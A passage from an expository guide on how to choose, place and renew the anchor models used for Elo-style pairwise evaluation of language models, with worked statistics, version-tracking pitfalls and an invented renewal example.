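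The re-scored answers show how the judges differ but not which is right, so some of those answers also need human labels. Human judges have to be replaced too. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions that relies on experts, notes that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that newer models become harder to add as the original experts become unavailable. Storing the answers would let a second group mark some of the same work as the first.

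## How to choose a panel and renew it

The right panel depends on what the evaluator wants to decide. To find out whether a new model beats its predecessor, an evaluator needs only the predecessor. To rank a few close rivals, they need opponents of about the same strength. To track progress over years, they need panel members that will still be available, and unchanged, when the next models are released.

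One panel can't always serve two of these purposes. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of agents trained to play a card game, each pair of the 50 best agents played 500 games, for a total of 612,500. Twenty agents also played 1,000 games each against two fixed opponents from outside the group, one that plays at random and one that follows set rules. The games among the 50 rate strong agents precisely relative to each other. The games against outsiders connect them to opponents that anyone could recreate years later, but games against a random player hardly separate two strong agents that both beat it nearly every time.

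### Deciding which comparisons matter

Don-Yehiya and colleagues end their study of anchors with a decision tree, and most of its branches avoid an outside anchor. When a model has a natural opponent, the evaluator should compare the two directly and draw no conclusions about other pairs. For example, someone who has changed a training method can compare the new model with one trained by the existing method.

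Direct comparison also needs far less data for the same precision. With 1,000 comparisons between two equally strong models, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 11 Elo points. If the evaluator instead compares each of them 500 times with an equally strong third model, the standard error is about 22 points, and reducing it to 11 takes 4,000 comparisons in total.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models if there are at most three and no natural opponent. For three evenly matched models, this takes as many comparisons as using an outside anchor but cuts the variance of each estimated gap by two thirds, because each pair is compared both directly and indirectly through the third model.

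Even with four or more models, an evaluator may not need a full ranking. Suppose a paper proposes a new method, a version that uses less compute, and an enhanced version. Its readers want to know whether the method beats a standard baseline, whether the enhanced version beats the method, and how much worse the lower-compute version is than the method. The paper can report those win rates and omit the other pairs.

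For a full ranking, Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest using existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest models as anchors, then testing the remaining candidates on a small sample. Comparing all 22 of their models with each other on ten prompts would take 2,310 judgments, about a seventh of a full run with one anchor, and would show how informative each candidate is. In their ten-prompt trials, estimated informativeness ranged from 42% for o3 to 65% for o3-mini and GPT-4.5. A pilot this small can identify bad anchors, but a difference of two or three points between middling candidates is probably noise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also recommend publishing the chosen anchor's informativeness with the results.

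The cutoff at three models applies when the evaluator compares every pair on every prompt. The evaluator can instead compare many pairs on a few prompts each. For equally strong models, spreading a fixed number of judgments evenly over all pairs gives half the variance of using one of the models as the anchor, whatever the size of the group. The advantage shrinks when the models differ widely in strength, because more pairs are lopsided. An anchor is still convenient for a leaderboard that adds models one at a time, because each new model needs only one opponent and the old scores don't change.

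### Placing anchors among the targets

Suppose the targets are spread from 0 to 800 Elo. The evaluator can use one anchor at 400, or two at 200 and 600. The table gives the information per comparison, p(1 − p), for targets at different ratings.

| Target's position | One anchor at 400 | Nearer of two anchors | Both anchors, half the comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 800 | 0.083 | 0.183 | 0.106 |
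| 100 or 700 | 0.128 | 0.230 | 0.140 |
| 200 or 600 | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.166 |
| 300 or 500 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.179 |
| 400 | 0.250 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

If each target is compared only with the nearer anchor, a target at either end needs less than half as many comparisons as it would with one anchor. A target in the middle needs 37% more. For targets spread evenly over the range, the average information rises from 0.178 to 0.226. One anchor is better if most targets are within 100 points of the middle, and two are better if the strongest models matter most.

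An evaluator who uses two anchors also has to measure the gap between them. Suppose every pairing, including the one between the anchors, has 500 comparisons. For two targets near 800, the standard error of the gap between the targets falls from 38 points with one anchor to 26 with two. For one target at 0 and another at 800, it only falls from 38 to 37, because the error in the measured gap between the anchors offsets nearly all of the improvement.

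The evaluator won't know beforehand which anchor is nearer the target, but about 20 comparisons with each will usually show it, much as the first rounds of Swiss-style matching do. The evaluator is most likely to pick the wrong anchor when the target is about halfway between the two, and the choice then makes little difference.

With an anchor every 400 points, every target is within 200 points of one, and adding more anchors can raise the information per comparison by at most 37%. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates language models at games, and its chess ratings for 39 models span about 1,650 points. A panel covering that range would need about four anchors.

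### Using several anchors from different families

Comparing every target with both anchors gives less information on average (0.158) than comparing it with a single anchor in the middle. The reason to use both anyway is that results may be intransitive, since some quirk may help a target against one anchor in particular.

Suppose these quirks shift the apparent gap between a target and an anchor by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30 Elo points. With one anchor, the quirks add an error of 42 points to the gap between two targets. Using three anchors with unrelated quirks reduces that error to 24 points. If the three anchors come from one family and their quirks have a correlation of 0.6, they count as only 1.4 independent anchors, and the error is still 36 points.

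Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested larger panels by adding anchors one at a time, in 40 random orders, until all 22 models were anchors. Agreement with the full ranking rose and varied less as the panel grew. Part of that rise is guaranteed, since the ranking from all 22 anchors is the full ranking. Each extra anchor added about 16,500 judgments, and the experiment doesn't show whether using them on new prompts would have helped more.

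That experiment didn't compare mixed panels with panels from a single family, so the case for mixing families depends on indirect evidence, mainly that related models often behave alike. As with shared errors, an evaluator should check how similar the members' results are instead of assuming that models from different developers behave differently.

Mixing the panel also doesn't remove a judge's preference for its own family. Suppose the judge adds 40 points to every model in its family. A target from that family then gains 40 points relative to a target from outside it, whether or not the anchor belongs to the family. The evaluator has to fix this by changing or correcting the judge.

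### How long different members last

Hosted models are often the only ones strong enough to challenge the newest targets, but their owners can withdraw them. Artificial Analysis's version history shows that the firm had to replace two of its judges in the first half of 2026 because Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A hosted panel member can disappear in the same way.

An updated model can also keep almost the same name. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on July 31 that DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 1559 on its GDPval-AA v2 benchmark, up from 1189 for the previous DeepSeek V4 Flash. A target that won half of its comparisons with the old version should win 11% against the new one. If an evaluator had recorded the panel member only as "DeepSeek V4 Flash" and switched to the update without noticing, every target would have seemed to get much worse.

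An evaluator can keep a copy of the exact version of an open-weight model. Artificial Analysis used one, Qwen3 235B, to play the customer in a test of customer-service agents, partly for its "consistent checkpoint availability". But the same weights can perform differently depending on how they are run. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026), a model judged how well other models continued the openings of web pages. LLaDA-8B was rated 947 when run in full and 866 with a shortcut that reused earlier computation to save time. An evaluator should therefore keep the software and settings along with the weights.

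Stored answers don't change, and comparing a new target with them requires only judging. But they work only for the original prompts, and the evaluator can't get answers to new ones if the model that wrote them is no longer available. Publishing the answers also lets developers train their models to beat those specific answers.

#### Work by professionals

Human work can be reused for as long as stored answers, and it gives the score a clearer meaning. OpenAI's GDPval covers workplace tasks in 44 occupations, such as writing documents and making spreadsheets and presentations. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the field sees a task and two unlabeled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human professional, and ranks them. If a model wins 50% of these comparisons, the experts rate its work as highly as the professionals' work. That result is easier to interpret than a tie with an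 older model.

Models can outgrow human opponents too. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale of its own version of the benchmark so that human experts' work scores 1000. On that scale, the DeepSeek model at 1559 should win 96% of its comparisons with the experts' work, and each comparison would provide only about 15% as much information as an evenly matched one. The judges in this version are AI models, which may rate other models' work higher than human experts would, so the 96% isn't a direct measure of how the model compares with professionals.

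By October, Artificial Analysis had fixed the scale to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead. Human work can stay in a panel after it stops being the main reference. A few hundred comparisons with it will show roughly where professional work falls on the scale, and comparisons with stronger opponents will separate the leading models.

### Choosing which rating to fix

In a large pool where models are compared with many different opponents, fixing one model's rating only sets the zero point. The choice of which model to fix still affects the published margins of error, because each margin covers the uncertainty in the gap between a model's rating and the fixed one.

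The tournament by Draxler and colleagues had 167 players and 87,958 matches. They fixed the rating of one of their own models, with 1.3 billion parameters, at 1000 because it was in the cluster of models they wanted to compare. Their main models then had 95% margins of about 30 to 39 points. They also entered the human text as a player, and it got a rating of 1264, with an interval from 1214 to 1322. If they had fixed the human text's rating instead, the 1.3-billion-parameter model would have had the same uncertainty, about 54 points either way. The estimated gaps between the models would not have changed.

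Players far below the cluster had margins of error of 45 to 90 points, but they had played fewer matches, so their distance from the cluster doesn't fully explain the wide margins. The main models had each played at least 4,400 matches, facing 22 opponents on each of 200 prompts. If those results were independent, the margins would be only about 15 points. They were wider because each model reused the same 200 answers across its matches, so adding opponents does not make up for having few prompts.

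*Schedule, Rank, Profile* sets the lowest-rated model in each game to 0. This avoids negative ratings, but every rating moves if a weaker model joins or the weakest one leaves.

A named model near the middle is safer, as long as the name identifies one version. In late November 2026, the top model on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5, was rated 1866, and the fixed model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its "max" setting, was rated 1600. A later build called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was rated 1746 at the same setting, so confusing the two would move the whole scale by 146 points.

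### Replacing members without breaking the series

Even a well-chosen panel eventually becomes too weak. An evaluator can plan for that from the start:

1. Publish a rule for when to replace panel members.
2. When the rule applies, run the old and new panels side by side, with the same prompts and judge.
3. Estimate the shift between the two scales from models that met both panels.
4. Publish the new scores under a new version number, with the shift and its margin of error.
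5. Recompute the ranking with each panel member left out.

A rule written in advance prevents the evaluator from changing the panel because of how a particular model scored. A reasonable rule is to begin renewing the panel once several new targets in a row win more than 85% of their comparisons with its strongest member. At that point a comparison still gives about half the maximum information, so the old panel works well enough to be compared with the new one. Renewal should also begin when a provider announces that it will withdraw a hosted member.

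The overlap is necessary because ratings from separate fits "cannot simply be subtracted" (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026). The paper's margins of error also leave out the effects of new answers, a different judge or a redesigned tournament. The gap between two series may therefore be less certain than the small margin on each suggests.

It helps to change one thing at a time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis updated the judges of GDPval-AA in one version and moved the fixed point of the scale in the next. But the later version also introduced a new rating formula, so the change in published scores combined the effects of the new formula and the new fixed point. The firm notes that the order of the models stayed largely the same.

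Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a better example of how to report a change. In August 2026 it replaced the grading models for several tests and published the effect on its overall index. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. It then moved all published results to the new version. An evaluator who has kept the old targets' answers can do the same with a new panel if the prompts stay the same.

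Another option is to freeze each model's rating when it joins. Artificial Analysis does this when it adds results from AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, to its index. It subtracts 500 from the frozen rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model's contribution to the index then stays the same when new models arrive. But two models whose ratings were frozen months apart were compared against different pools, and later comparisons can't correct an early error. All models rated above 2,500 would also get the same score, so the firm reserves the right to change these limits as models improve.

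#### A worked renewal

In this invented example, a leaderboard compares every target with one anchor, K, on 500 prompts and fixes K's rating at 1000. It starts a renewal when three targets in a row win more than 85% of their comparisons. The latest three win 88%, 91% and 92%. The last two, X and Y, lead K by about 400 and 425 rating points, but the difference between their win rates is one percentage point, which is smaller than its standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

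The evaluator chooses three open-weight models, L, M and N, from different developers. Comparisons among them put L at 900 and N at 1100 on a new scale with M at 1000. The evaluator then measures six older targets, spread across the range, against the new panel. Their old ratings are higher than their new ones by 281, 290, 296, 303, 309 and 321 points.

The average shift is 300 points, with a standard error of about 6. The evaluator also checks that the shift doesn't grow with model strength, because that would mean one scale is stretched. A model rated 1100 on the new scale would therefore be rated about 1400 on the old one, with a 95% margin of about 15 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because all six old ratings depend on the same 500 answers from K.

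That margin matters only when someone compares a new score with an old one. If each renewal adds an independent standard error of 6 points, ten renewals add about 19. Any consistent bias grows faster, as it does in a long chain of models. The evaluator can check for accumulated error by keeping K's answers and occasionally comparing them with a later panel's.

#### Leaving out one member at a time

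In the same invented example, X and Y each meet all three new members on 500 prompts.

| Target | Wins against L | Wins against M | Wins against N |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| Y | 74% | 62% | 60% |

The evaluator keeps the panel's ratings fixed and fits a rating for each target, first with the whole panel and then without each member.

| Panel | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
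| L, M and N | 1100 | 1116 | Y by 16 |
| Without L | 1100 | 1129 | Y by 29 |
| Without M | 1100 | 1133 | Y by 33 |
| Without N | 1100 | 1084 | X by 16 |

Y leads only when N is in the panel. Based on its results against L and M, Y should win about 48% of the time against N, but it wins 60%. With 500 prompts, that difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. A wrong rating for N wouldn't explain it either, because X does exactly as well against N as its other results predict. Something about Y works particularly well against N. For example, N may write unusually short answers while the judge prefers Y's longer ones.

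Y's 16-point lead with the full panel has a standard error of about 13 points, so the evaluator would have no good reason to put Y ahead even without this check. The leaderboard should show X and Y as tied and publish their results against each member. The same order in every row would have ruled out dependence on any single member, but not an effect that all three share. A fourth member from another developer would help show whether N is the exception or other models also struggle against Y.
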